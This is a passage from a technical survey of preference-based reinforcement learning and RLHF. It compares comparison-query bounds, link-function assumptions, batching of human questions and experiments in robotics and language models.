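Suppose the maximum trajectory reward is 10 but no single action loses more than 1. Then κ_adv is 5.1 instead of 22,000. If we leave out the remaining powers of H, the comparison term falls from 1.9 × 10¹³ to about a million per step, or 2 × 10⁸ for 200 steps. That total is a hundredth of the dynamics term, so the saving returns. κ_adv falls little if one action can ruin the whole episode, as it can for a robot at the top of a staircase, because B_adv is then close to r_max. The theorem also assumes known dynamics, though Zhan and colleagues say that the reward-free exploration used in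 REGIME would handle unknown dynamics.

This saving requires the person to answer a much harder question. Someone comparing two recordings can see what happened, but someone comparing two actions has to predict what the best policy would do next and how likely each outcome is, which is close to what the agent explores the environment to find out. The version of AURORA for episodes requires less of the person, but its guarantee is only relative to the expert's own policy. Answers about advantages are also harder to reuse because they depend on the dynamics, so they may no longer apply when the robot moves to a new home.

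### Pairing alternatives of similar quality

The flat ends of the curve also matter less if people mostly compare alternatives that are close in reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that answer a prompt, which is a one-step decision. It traces the exponential factor to the choice of the second response, which several earlier algorithms drew from a fixed reference model. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 9 and 10. The candidates win 99.988% and 99.995% of comparisons against the reference, but 50% and 73% against a response with a reward of 9.

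The SE-POPO algorithm improves the opponent in stages. During each stage, the second response always comes from the same policy, called the sampler. The learner looks for a policy that beats the sampler as often as possible, with a bonus for policies whose win rate could still turn out to be high. The policy it finds becomes the sampler for the next stage.

The proof converts win rates back into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the sampler's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

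r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[Pr(y* beats y′) − Pr(y beats y′)],

where R_max is the width of the reward range. The factor is linear in R_max because y* wins at least half its comparisons with y′, so a response far below y* must lose noticeably more often. The inequality can fail only when y is already more than 1 better than the sampler's response. Making the learner's policy the new sampler removes that lead, and a range of R_max leaves room for only about R_max such improvements. The resulting number of samples is polynomial in the reward range. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor in the same way, by minimizing losses in preference probability instead of reward.

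Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the choice of opponent can matter a great deal. In one example, three options are worth 0, r_max and r_max − 2, and a fixed reference policy nearly always picks the option worth 0. Both good options beat it almost every time, so these comparisons barely distinguish between them. If the reference policy picks the good options rarely enough, an optimistic learner that always compares against it has at least a 1/64 chance of still losing at least 0.01 per round after up to exp(r_max)/2 rounds. For r_max = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

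Drawing both options from the current policy can fail too. Li and Yan give an example in which the learner keeps comparing two equally poor options with each other, although what it needs to know is how they compare with a third. Their own algorithm draws one option from the current policy and one from the previous round's, like PR-LSVI. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, its regret over T rounds with A options is

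Õ((A^(3/2)·r_max^(3/2) + A²·r_max)·√T).

With 10 options, reaching a given average loss takes about 230 times as many rounds when r_max is 10 as when it is 1. In REGIME's bound, the same increase in r_max multiplies the number of comparisons by 19 million.

| Approach | Growth of the comparison bound with the reward range | Setting of the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REGIME (Zhan and colleagues) | exp(2r_max) | Whole trajectories, unknown dynamics |
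| REGIME with the likelihood-ratio bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | exp(r_max) | Whole trajectories |
| REGIME-action (Zhan and colleagues) | exp(2B_adv) | Single actions, known dynamics |
| Local slope of the link function (Ben Yahmed and colleagues) | exp(r_max), but only in a smaller term | One-step decisions |
| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | Polynomial | One-step decisions with prompts |
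| Opponent from the previous round (Li and Yan) | r_max³ | Bandit: a fixed list of options, no prompts |

The two polynomial bounds therefore hold only for bandits, if we count choosing a response to a prompt as a contextual bandit. When people compare trajectories, the bounds can't extend to every environment with random outcomes, because of the risky route. Both algorithms also request an answer in every round, so they reduce the number of comparisons without decoupling it from the number of samples.

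Pairing alternatives of similar quality also conflicts with exploring first, because the learner needs rough estimates of their quality before it can pair them. It gets these estimates from earlier answers, which REGIME doesn't have when it selects its pairs.

### When no number of comparisons is enough

The results so far assume that the learner knows the link function and that the function's slope is positive everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that if either assumption fails, the best policy may be impossible to identify, even for a learner that knows the dynamics and every preference probability exactly.

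Both examples involve a choice between two policies. In terms of the robot, one policy is a safe route that always gives a mediocre crossing, and the other is a gamble that gives either an excellent or a poor one. For each example, the table shows two explanations that fit all the answers.

| Example | Explanation | Excellent | Mediocre | Poor | Average of the gamble | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
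| Judge who never errs, 50% chance of excellent | First reward | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | Safe route |
| | Second reward | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Gamble |
| Unknown link, 61% chance of excellent | Logistic link | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | Safe route |
| | Link with a bend | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.005 | Gamble |

In the first example, the link function is a step, so the human always prefers the better crossing. The answers give the order of the three crossings but not how much better one is than another, and the gamble depends on those differences. Under a known logistic link, the human sometimes prefers the worse crossing, and the frequency of these inconsistent answers shows how large the difference between two crossings is.

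In the second example, the excellent crossing beats the mediocre one 70% of the time and the poor one 90.3% of the time, and the mediocre one beats the poor one 80% of the time. A logistic link with the rewards in the third row fits these figures. So does a link that rises with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 after that, with the rewards in the last row. The published proof gives the gamble a 39% chance of the excellent crossing, but the safe route is then better under both sets of rewards. If the gamble's two probabilities are exchanged, so that this chance is 61%, the two sets of rewards favor different routes, as the example requires.

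The second example is less damaging than the first. The two explanations lead to different choices only if the chance of an excellent crossing is between 60% and about 62%, and the wrong choice is then only slightly worse than the right one. In the first example, the wrong choice is worse by 0.25 on a scale where the crossings differ by at most 1.5. Neither problem occurs in a deterministic environment, because the learner only needs the order of the trajectories to find the best one.

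A learner can also give up on rewards and pursue a different goal. Wang and colleagues study the von Neumann winner, a possibly random policy that wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy. Such a policy exists even if preferences are cyclic. In the example with the judge who never errs, the safe route and the gamble both qualify, since each beats the other half the time, so the goal ignores a difference in reward that may matter to the person. The known bounds also lose the separation of the two costs. For finite environments in which preferences depend only on the final state, Wang and colleagues need

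Õ(H³|S|²|A|/ε²)

episodes and the same number of comparisons.

### Learning without knowing the link function

Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), still aim to maximize reward, although the link function σ is unknown. They assume that σ is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, so that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), with a positive slope at zero. They also assume that the value of a policy changes smoothly with its parameters.

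1. Change all the parameters slightly in a random direction v.
2. Run the old and the new policy to produce N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch.
3. For each pair, ask which batch has the higher average reward.
4. If the new policy wins the majority, move the parameters along v. Otherwise move them the opposite way.

The algorithm needs only the sign of the difference in value, so it never has to convert a win rate into a reward. The person compares batches of crossings, and when a batch is large, its average reward is close to the policy's value, so the better policy usually wins. Comparisons of single crossings don't provide that information, which is why this doesn't contradict the impossibility result for unknown links.

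Zhang and Ying show that comparing single trajectories can favor the worse policy. In their example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability p, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. The second policy averages 1 + p, so it is better whenever p is positive. But it wins most comparisons only if p is above 0.277 under a logistic link, or above 0.375 with a judge who never errs. Below these values, more answers make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking. Single trajectories are enough if the link function is linear over the whole range of rewards, because the average preference across trajectory pairs then equals the preference between the policies' average rewards.

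When total rewards lie between 0 and H, comparisons of larger batches, with D recordings each, may fail to detect differences in value up to order H/√D. If H is 10, by this argument, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes batches of about 10,000 recordings, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches. Answering one such query could take weeks of viewing, although it counts as a single comparison.

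The guarantee is also weaker than REGIME's. It concerns the gradient of the value, which is small near any stationary policy, including one that is only locally best. After T updates of a policy with d parameters, the expected size of the gradient is at most of order

√d·( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √H/D^(1/4) ).

The algorithm compares policies that are nearly equal, so the only slope in the bound is the one at zero, and there is no factor like κ. But reducing the gradient to g takes on the order of d³H/g⁶ comparisons, where d is now the number of policy parameters, about 6,000 in Zhang and Ying's experiments on simulated robots.

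Those experiments compared single trajectories and replaced logistic answers with answers from a linear link. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average final return of a similar method that assumes a logistic link fell from 1,734 to 1,346, while Sign-SZPO's fell only from 1,589 to 1,542. The robots' movements were mostly deterministic, so the test didn't include the kind of gamble that makes single comparisons misleading. It also used many answers per update, with 101 simulated judges comparing the two trajectories.

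### Several imperfect judges

Even with a known link function, people may answer according to a slightly different reward from the one the learner is supposed to maximize. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* allows for this with M sources that each label the same pair of trajectories in every episode. A source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, but over K episodes the absolute differences must add up to at most ω. For linear models with known dynamics, the regret is at most of order

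d_T·√(K/M) + d_T·ω,

where d_T is the number of reward features. If the dynamics are unknown and have d_P features, the bound becomes

d_T·√(K/M) + ω·(d_T + H·d_P) + √(H²d_P³K).

More labels per pair reduce only the first term. For 20 features of each kind and 200 steps, the last term is about 900 times as large as the first even with one source, so a hundred labels per pair would lower the bound by only about 0.1%. Extra labels are more useful when the dynamics are known. The first term divided by K is d_T/√(KM), which depends only on the total number of labels. Ten labels on each pair lower it as much as one label on each of ten times as many pairs, which helps when robot episodes are hard to collect.

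Adding sources does not remove the term in ω. In the proof, one of two actions is slightly better, but every source answers at random, so the labels contain no information about which action is better. The sources stay within their budget if the better action's ideal win rate is ½ + ω/K. Any learner then loses on the order of ω on at least one version of the problem.

A learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can do much worse than this, with regret of order ω√K. With K = 10⁶ and ω = 100, that is 100,000 instead of about 1,100 for a single source, ignoring constants and dimensions. The proposed algorithm avoids multiplying ω by √K by giving less weight to episodes in which its uncertainty is high, where a biased label could do the most damage.

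These bounds contain no κ because they measure regret as the lost probability of beating a fixed reference policy. A policy that earns 9 more units of reward than the reference and one that earns 10 more differ by less than 0.01 percentage points on this measure, so the learner can have almost no regret and still miss a full unit of reward.

Where the curve is flat, even a small error rate in the answers can hide large reward differences. Suppose people press the wrong button in 1% of comparisons. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 10 then wins about 99% of the time. From that rate, a learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model infers a difference of about 4.6, and collecting more answers doesn't correct the error.

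## Computable selection, batches of questions and experimental results

REGIME would be impractical in most environments even if people answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, because it repeatedly searches for the two policies whose expected features differ most in the norm of Σ⁻¹. An efficient algorithm for that search would also solve problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The methods that researchers have run replace the search with tractable steps, such as planning for a random reward or picking from a pool of recorded trajectories.

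### Why the most informative pair is hard to find

Planning for an ordinary reward is easy because expected rewards add up. A planner can work backwards from the last step, and the best action in one state doesn't depend on what the agent would do in states it might have reached instead.

A norm of expected features doesn't split up in this way. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability and turns once, with feature +1 for left and −1 for right. A policy's expected feature is the average of its choices in the two rooms. Compared with a robot that stands still and has feature 0, a policy that turns the same way in both rooms differs by 1, and a policy that turns left in one room and right in the other doesn't differ at all. Whether left is the more informative choice in the kitchen therefore depends on what the robot would do in the hall, even though each episode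 starts in only one room.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) describes this obstacle for a learner that receives a numerical score for each whole trajectory. Its first algorithm maximizes the estimated value of a policy plus a norm of the policy's expected visits to each state-action pair. The norm is convex, and maximizing a convex function over the set of possible visit frequencies is NP-hard in general. Trying every policy is also impractical, because there are A^(SH) deterministic ones. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

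The pair search includes the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, even if every episode has one step and the learner knows the dynamics. In the maximum cut problem, n towns are connected by roads, and the goal is to divide the towns into two groups so that as many roads as possible run between the groups. Suppose the robot starts in a random town and chooses group 1 or group 2. Each road has its own feature, to which the choices in its two end towns contribute with opposite signs. The expected feature of a road is then 0 if both towns choose the same group and ±2/n if they don't, so the squared length of a policy's expected features is 4/n² times the number of roads between its two groups. REGIME begins with a design matrix proportional to the identity, so its first pair would consist of a policy that maximizes this number and the policy that makes the opposite choice in every town.

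### RPO: a random reward instead of a search

Efroni and colleagues avoid the search by adding random noise to the estimated reward and planning for the noisy reward. The noise is normal with a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it is large in directions that earlier feedback barely measured. As in PR-LSVI's query test, the typical size of the random reward difference is proportional to the norm that REGIME maximizes. In the example with two rooms, the noise is a single random weight on turning left. Planning separately for each room gives a left turn in both if the weight is positive and a right turn in both if it is negative, and both policies are as far as possible from standing still.

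Replacing the norm with noise weakens the guarantee. With known dynamics, the regret bound of Efroni and colleagues over K episodes rises from SAH√K to (SA)^(3/2)·H√K.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply the same idea to comparisons in their Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO) algorithm. Each of its T rounds runs as follows.

1. Fit the reward weights θ̂ to all earlier answers by maximum likelihood.
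2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution with covariance β²Σ⁻¹, where β is the radius of the confidence set for θ. The mean is θ̂ if the goal is low regret and zero if only the final policy counts.
3. Give these weights to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the solver, which returns a policy within 1/√T of the best one for that reward.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and ask a person which trajectory is better.

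The version for a good final policy then averages the estimates θ̂ from all rounds and calls the solver once more.

Random rewards don't solve the maximum cut problem, and the proof doesn't need them to. It is enough that the drawn reward is sometimes optimistic, meaning that its best policy appears to improve on the previous one by at least as much as any plausible reward would allow. This happens with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about 8.6%, in every round. The resulting bounds are

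Regret(T) = Õ(√(κd³T)) and V(best) − V(final) = Õ(√(κd³/T)),

so κd³/ε² comparisons are enough for an ε-optimal policy. REGIME's bound is κ²d²/ε². For 20 features, an accuracy of 0.1 and a maximum trajectory reward of 1, RPO's bound is about four times as large, at 4 million comparisons without constants. With a maximum reward of 5, REGIME's bound is more than seven times as large as RPO's, because it contains κ² instead of κ.

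RPO works in any environment for which a solver exists, whereas Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI, which also draws random rewards, requires a linear Markov decision process. RPO's regret bound also grows like d^(3/2) instead of d³. But T counts only the rounds of comparison, and the solver may need a whole training run in each round. The theorems therefore bound N_hum but not N_env, which depends on the solver.

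In the version for a final policy, the random weights have mean zero and a covariance that depends on the recorded feature differences but not on the answers. The agent could therefore collect all T pairs first, have people judge them in one batch, and then compute the estimates θ̂. The published algorithm doesn't do this, but doing so would give the same schedule as REGIME without the intractable search.

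### LRPO-OD: fewer interruptions

When the goal is low regret, RPO needs an answer before it can start the next round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' second algorithm, LRPO-OD (L for "lazy", OD for "optimal design"), collects many pairs before each pause for answers.

1. Fit θ̂ to all earlier answers, and have the solver compute a policy π′ for it. Both stay fixed for the whole batch.
2. In each round, draw random weights around θ̂, let the solver find a policy for them, and run it once. Run π′ once as well, and add the two trajectories to a pool as a pair. Nobody answers a question yet.
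3. Continue until the determinant of the design matrix, computed as if people had judged every pair in the pool, exceeds 1 + C times its value at the last update. C is a constant that the user chooses.
4. Select pairs from the pool one at a time, always taking the pair that increases the determinant most. This is a greedy form of D-optimal design, the statistical criterion that maximizes the determinant.
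5. Stop selecting when the determinant reaches the value from step 3, or when there are as many questions as pairs in the pool. Send the questions to people, who can answer them in parallel.

The greedy choice takes little time because the pool is a finite list. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, so a pair adds less if similar pairs have already been selected. For functions of this kind, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest increase possible with the same number of questions.

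The bound on the number of batches follows from the determinant. Every batch multiplies it by more than 1 + C. If feature differences have length at most 1, then T of them can raise it from λᵈ to at most (λ + T/d)ᵈ, so the number of batches is at most

(d/log(1 + C))·log(1 + T/(λd)).

For 20 features, a million rounds, C = 1 and λ close to 1, this gives 312 batches of about 3,200 pairs each. Raising C to 9 reduces the number of batches to at most 94 but makes the regret bound, Õ(√((1 + C)κd³T)), about 2.2 times as large. Efroni and colleagues had already used such a trigger to save computing time, since preparing the noise takes about (SA)³ operations. In LRPO-OD, the trigger means that people don't have to answer after every round.

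The theorem limits the number of batches but not the total number of queries. In the worst case, LRPO-OD still queries roughly as many pairs as it collects. No algorithm with regret of order √T could do much better, because some problems require order T comparisons to achieve that regret.

### Total questions, waiting and repetition

When LRPO-OD asks fewer questions than there are pairs in the pool, it has to ask about some pairs more than once. Suppose the reward has one feature and the determinant starts at 1. The agent collects ten pairs with a feature difference of 0.3 and then one with a difference of 1. Judging all eleven would raise the determinant to 1 + 10 × 0.09 + 1 = 2.9. Greedy selection instead picks the last pair twice, which raises the determinant to 3. It needs two questions instead of eleven, but both show the same two recordings.

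The same holds with any number of features. Every pair with a nonzero feature difference increases the determinant, so a selection without repeats can't reach the determinant of the whole pool until it includes all such pairs. As with Kong and Yang's repeated labels, a second answer from the same person may add no information. The learner could instead run the same two policies again for new recordings, or avoid repeats and accept a slightly smaller determinant.

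The number of comparisons therefore doesn't measure two other burdens on people: how often learning pauses for their answers and how often they see the same recordings.

| Algorithm | Bound on total questions | Rounds of waiting | Same recordings again? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REGIME | κ²d²/ε² | 1 | No |
| P2R | d_R²κ²/g(ε)² | Up to d_R | Yes, many times |
| PR-LSVI | d⁴γ⁴/u² | One per question | No |
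| RPO, low regret | T | T | No |
| RPO, final policy | κd³/ε² | T as published, 1 if answers come last | No |
| LRPO-OD | Order T | Order d·log T | Yes, whenever it saves questions |

The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. REGIME may select the same two policies several times, but the agent runs them again for each question.

If a company sends questions to an outside labelling firm and gets the answers a day later, LRPO-OD's 312 batches take most of a year, compared with a day for REGIME's single batch. But unlike REGIME, LRPO-OD can use early answers to choose later questions. It centres its random rewards on the current estimate, so later batches contain more and more policies the person is likely to approve of.

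### The Cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms in Nvidia's Isaac Lab simulator, on a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right. A program generated the answers to the comparison queries from the task's built-in reward. They compared ten runs each of RPO, LRPO-OD and a version of LRPO-OD that collects batches but queries every pair.

Each run had 30 rounds. In each round, the solver, a standard algorithm called PPO, took 30 training steps, and the agent then recorded five 150-step trajectories for each of the two policies. RPO therefore used at most 150 comparison questions. All three algorithms achieved about the same reward as PPO trained directly on the true reward, and LRPO-OD achieved the highest reward with the fewest questions. The paper shows LRPO-OD's number of questions only as a curve. In a second test, in which only the final policy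 counted, LRPO-OD again needed the fewest questions. The agents performed poorly during training in this test, as expected from pure exploration.

The PPO baseline read the true reward 4,915,200 times, far more than the 150 comparisons. Reading a programmed reward takes no human time, however, so this contrast is little evidence of the value of selecting questions. It also leaves out RPO's apparently greater use of environment samples. The baseline's figure is the product of 24, 4,096 and 50, which suggests 50 training steps with 98,304 environment steps each. If the 900 training steps of an RPO run were the same size, the agent took about 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. This hardly matters for a simulated cart, since a complete run took under three minutes on one computer.

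The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of D-optimal design, because no version used the same number of questions with randomly chosen pairs. On such a simple task, random selection might have worked as well. Any pair that LRPO-OD repeated received a new simulated answer, which makes repetition more useful than it would be with people.

### Unsupervised exploration in PEBBLE

Several years earlier, work in deep reinforcement learning had already combined exploration without a task reward with questions asked afterwards. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) first let a simulated robot explore for 10,000 steps. Its artificial reward was the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest previously recorded state, so the reward was higher in unfamiliar states. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so exploring first gives a person more varied behaviour to compare.

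PEBBLE then alternates between asking questions and training the policy. After each batch of answers, it updates a neural-network reward model and relabels all stored experience with the new predicted rewards. Environment samples from before the first question therefore remain useful for training the policy. The older method of Christiano and colleagues (2017) couldn't reuse samples this way because it learned only from fresh experience.

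In the main tests, a program answered the comparison queries according to the true reward, and each result came from ten runs. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward after 1,400 comparisons. A reimplementation of the older method received up to 2,100 comparisons and still performed worse than the corresponding agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched agents trained on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues removed components one at a time on a task with a four-legged robot and found that both the exploration phase and the relabelling improved the results.

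How the questions were chosen mattered less consistently. Asking about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, or whose answer was hardest to predict, worked better than random selection for the four-legged robot but brought no further gain on the two simpler tasks. A selection rule can improve little if random pairs already differ in the few features that matter.

Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves. They used 50 answers to teach a cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They used another 200 to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had earned the maximum score by using only one. Every clip lasted one second, and no task took more than an hour of human time. This shows that people can use the method, but the teachers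 knew the algorithm well, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary users.

Some later methods use even fewer comparisons because they start with more information. *UBP2* lists several that rely on demonstrations, a reward model from similar tasks or previously collected interactions, and argues that learning from scratch is a more realistic test. Yang and colleagues report using ten queries for OPRIDE, but the method also starts with an existing dataset of trajectories, so this count is not directly comparable with PEBBLE's 1,400. After fitting the reward, they lower the discount factor so that the agent relies less on distant rewards and errors in the learned reward do less harm.

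*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, makes use of old comparisons from an unreliable rater. Their algorithm, PSPL, forms initial beliefs about the reward and the dynamics from these comparisons, then explores online with new ones. They prove a bound on the final policy's expected shortfall, averaged over the prior, and report better results than existing methods on simulated control and image generation.

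### Questions about behaviour that never happened

Another way to separate comparison queries from environment samples is to learn a model of the environment and ask people to compare trajectories generated inside it. The agent doesn't have to carry out the behaviour that people judge, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with an algorithm called ReQueST. It first trains a model on trajectories from random policies. It then constructs new trajectories τ that maximize

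J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where J scores how useful the trajectory would be as a question and p(τ) is its probability under the model. Here λ controls how realistic the result has to be. With λ = 0 the trajectories may be impossible to understand, and with a very large λ they show only ordinary behaviour.

ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first selects trajectories on which several reward models disagree, and the second selects trajectories unlike any already labelled. The third selects trajectories with high predicted rewards, to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good, and the fourth selects trajectories with low predicted rewards, to collect examples of dangerous situations. The user labels every step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two trajectories.

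With simulated users, the method's final performance was at least twice that of the baselines when the agent started in a new situation. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model detected all unsafe states, and the agent trained with it never entered one. Agents trained with the baseline methods failed 75% of the time because the ordinary trajectories used to train their reward models contained no unsafe states.

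*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the idea with real people in a three-dimensional world, where the agent had to collect objects. People steered the agent during exploration to avoid danger, then gave feedback on simulated trajectories by sketching how the reward should change over time. The agents behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than a conventional learner did. When safety requires a person to steer the agent, collecting environment samples also takes human time. Here, exploration took 160 person-hours and feedback took 10, so halving the number of questions would have saved only about 3% of the total.

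In offline learning, nobody can collect new environment samples. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns the dynamics from existing trajectories and asks for comparisons between simulated ones. Its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learned better policies from far fewer comparisons than OPRL, which asks about the recorded trajectories. One test simulated both patients with sepsis and the answers to the comparisons. Doctors using such a system would not have to judge the records of real patients.

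The same experiments included PbOP, the coupled algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which could act in the environment. It found a better policy than Sim-OPRL with fewer comparisons because it could correct its model of the dynamics as it learned. Comparisons of simulated trajectories can't correct that model. If the model predicts a recovery that wouldn't happen, a person may correctly prefer the simulated outcome, and the learner will still choose the wrong treatment.

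*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares selection rules in simulation, using a learned model of how a robot's settings affect the outcome to construct questions. Random selection needed 958 questions to predict preferences with a 10% error rate. A rule that maximizes mutual information, the amount an answer is expected to reveal about the reward, needed 563, and a rule called Boundary Lookahead needed 413. When the test included only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead needed about 50. Most of the 413 questions therefore served to predict close choices, which have little effect on the quality of a policy.

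The advantage of mutual information shrank as the number of features grew, and in the largest test the rule needed more questions than random selection. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) had already pointed out that a learner using mutual information tries to identify every parameter of the reward, even one that hardly affects behaviour. This may contribute to the result, since more features may add more such parameters to waste questions on.

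Ellis and colleagues instead choose the question whose answer is expected to leave the remaining plausible rewards in closest agreement about behaviour, for instance about the ranking of a set of trajectories. In tests with a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task based on real datasets, this method improved on mutual information by up to 85% when the learned reward had to work in a new setting.

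### Choosing pairs for language models

A language model's environment is the text written so far, and its action is to append the next token, a word or part of one. The result of each action is known in advance, so there are no dynamics to explore. Liu and colleagues note that many methods simplify the problem further and treat a whole response as one action, with the prompt as the state. N_env then counts generated responses, which take computing time but no human time. The learner can generate a large pool of responses and only has to choose which pairs people should compare.

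The number of features is a bigger obstacle for language models than in the robot examples. Developers use a model's internal representation as the features for a reward model, and Liu and colleagues list its size as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. With 4,096 features, the worst-case lower bound d²/(46ε²) gives 36 million comparisons for an accuracy of 0.1. Developers use far fewer comparisons, so either preferences depend on much simpler combinations of these features or the learned rewards are less accurate than that.

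*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing prompts at random, as most developers do, can fail. In its counterexample, each of N prompts has two possible responses. For all prompts except one, the responses differ only in the first of two features. A learner that asks about far fewer than N randomly chosen prompts will probably miss the exception and learn nothing about the second feature. It then picks the wrong response to the exceptional prompt and loses log(N − 1) in reward. With 10,000 prompts and 100 questions, this happens with probability at least 98%, and the loss is 9.2.

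The size of that loss depends on how we measure performance. Das and colleagues count the loss on the worst prompt, but the same mistake produces an average loss of less than 0.001 over all 10,000 prompts. Random selection is therefore a serious problem only if rare prompts matter, as they may in safety tests.

Das and colleagues' algorithm, APO, searches all prompts and pairs of responses for the feature difference that earlier comparisons cover worst. Unlike REGIME, it weights each earlier comparison by the slope of the link function at the estimated reward difference, so it needs answers while it is still selecting questions. The loss on the worst prompt shrinks like 1/√T after T comparisons, with a factor of √κ. The experiments used a simplified version that selects questions in batches. When used to train GPT-2 on film reviews, this version learned better rewards and produced better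 responses than random selection. It also improved the responses of Gemma-2b on a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

APO can examine every pair because its pool is a list. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where such a list is impractical. Its system learns a person's taste in images by constructing prompts for an image generator. Each prompt has six parts, each drawn from a vocabulary of over a thousand entries, so there are more than 10¹⁸ possible prompts. The algorithm, ED-PBRL, therefore optimizes K policies that generate prompts, and people choose the best of the K resulting images.

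The algorithm's objective treats the K choices as equally likely and measures the information in a question by the covariance of the features across everything the policies produce. A summary of this covariance matrix is a concave function of how often the policies visit each state, so the algorithm can find the best design with the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly makes linear approximations of the objective. Each approximation assigns a reward to every state, and finding the policy that maximizes it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

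Optimising the objective is easier than REGIME's search because the objective does not account for several policies showing similar options in the same question. K copies of one random policy get the same score as K different policies with the same average behaviour. An exact calculation would subtract 1/K² times the sum of the covariances within the individual policies, and the result would no longer be concave. But the subtracted part is at most 1/K of the total, so with four images per question, the true information is at least three quarters of the objective's value.

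Schacht and colleagues tested ED-PBRL on ten visual styles, with GPT-4.1-mini in place of a human judge. After 10 to 50 prompt sequences with six choices each, the learned reward predicted about 60% of new choices correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Prompts from random exploration gave less accurate predictions with fewer training sequences. In another version, four language models based on GPT-2 write the prompts without a fixed vocabulary. Its objective is no longer concave, so the guarantee of finding the best design doesn't apply. The models learned to write four clearly different kinds of prompts, but the test didn't measure how many questions this would save.
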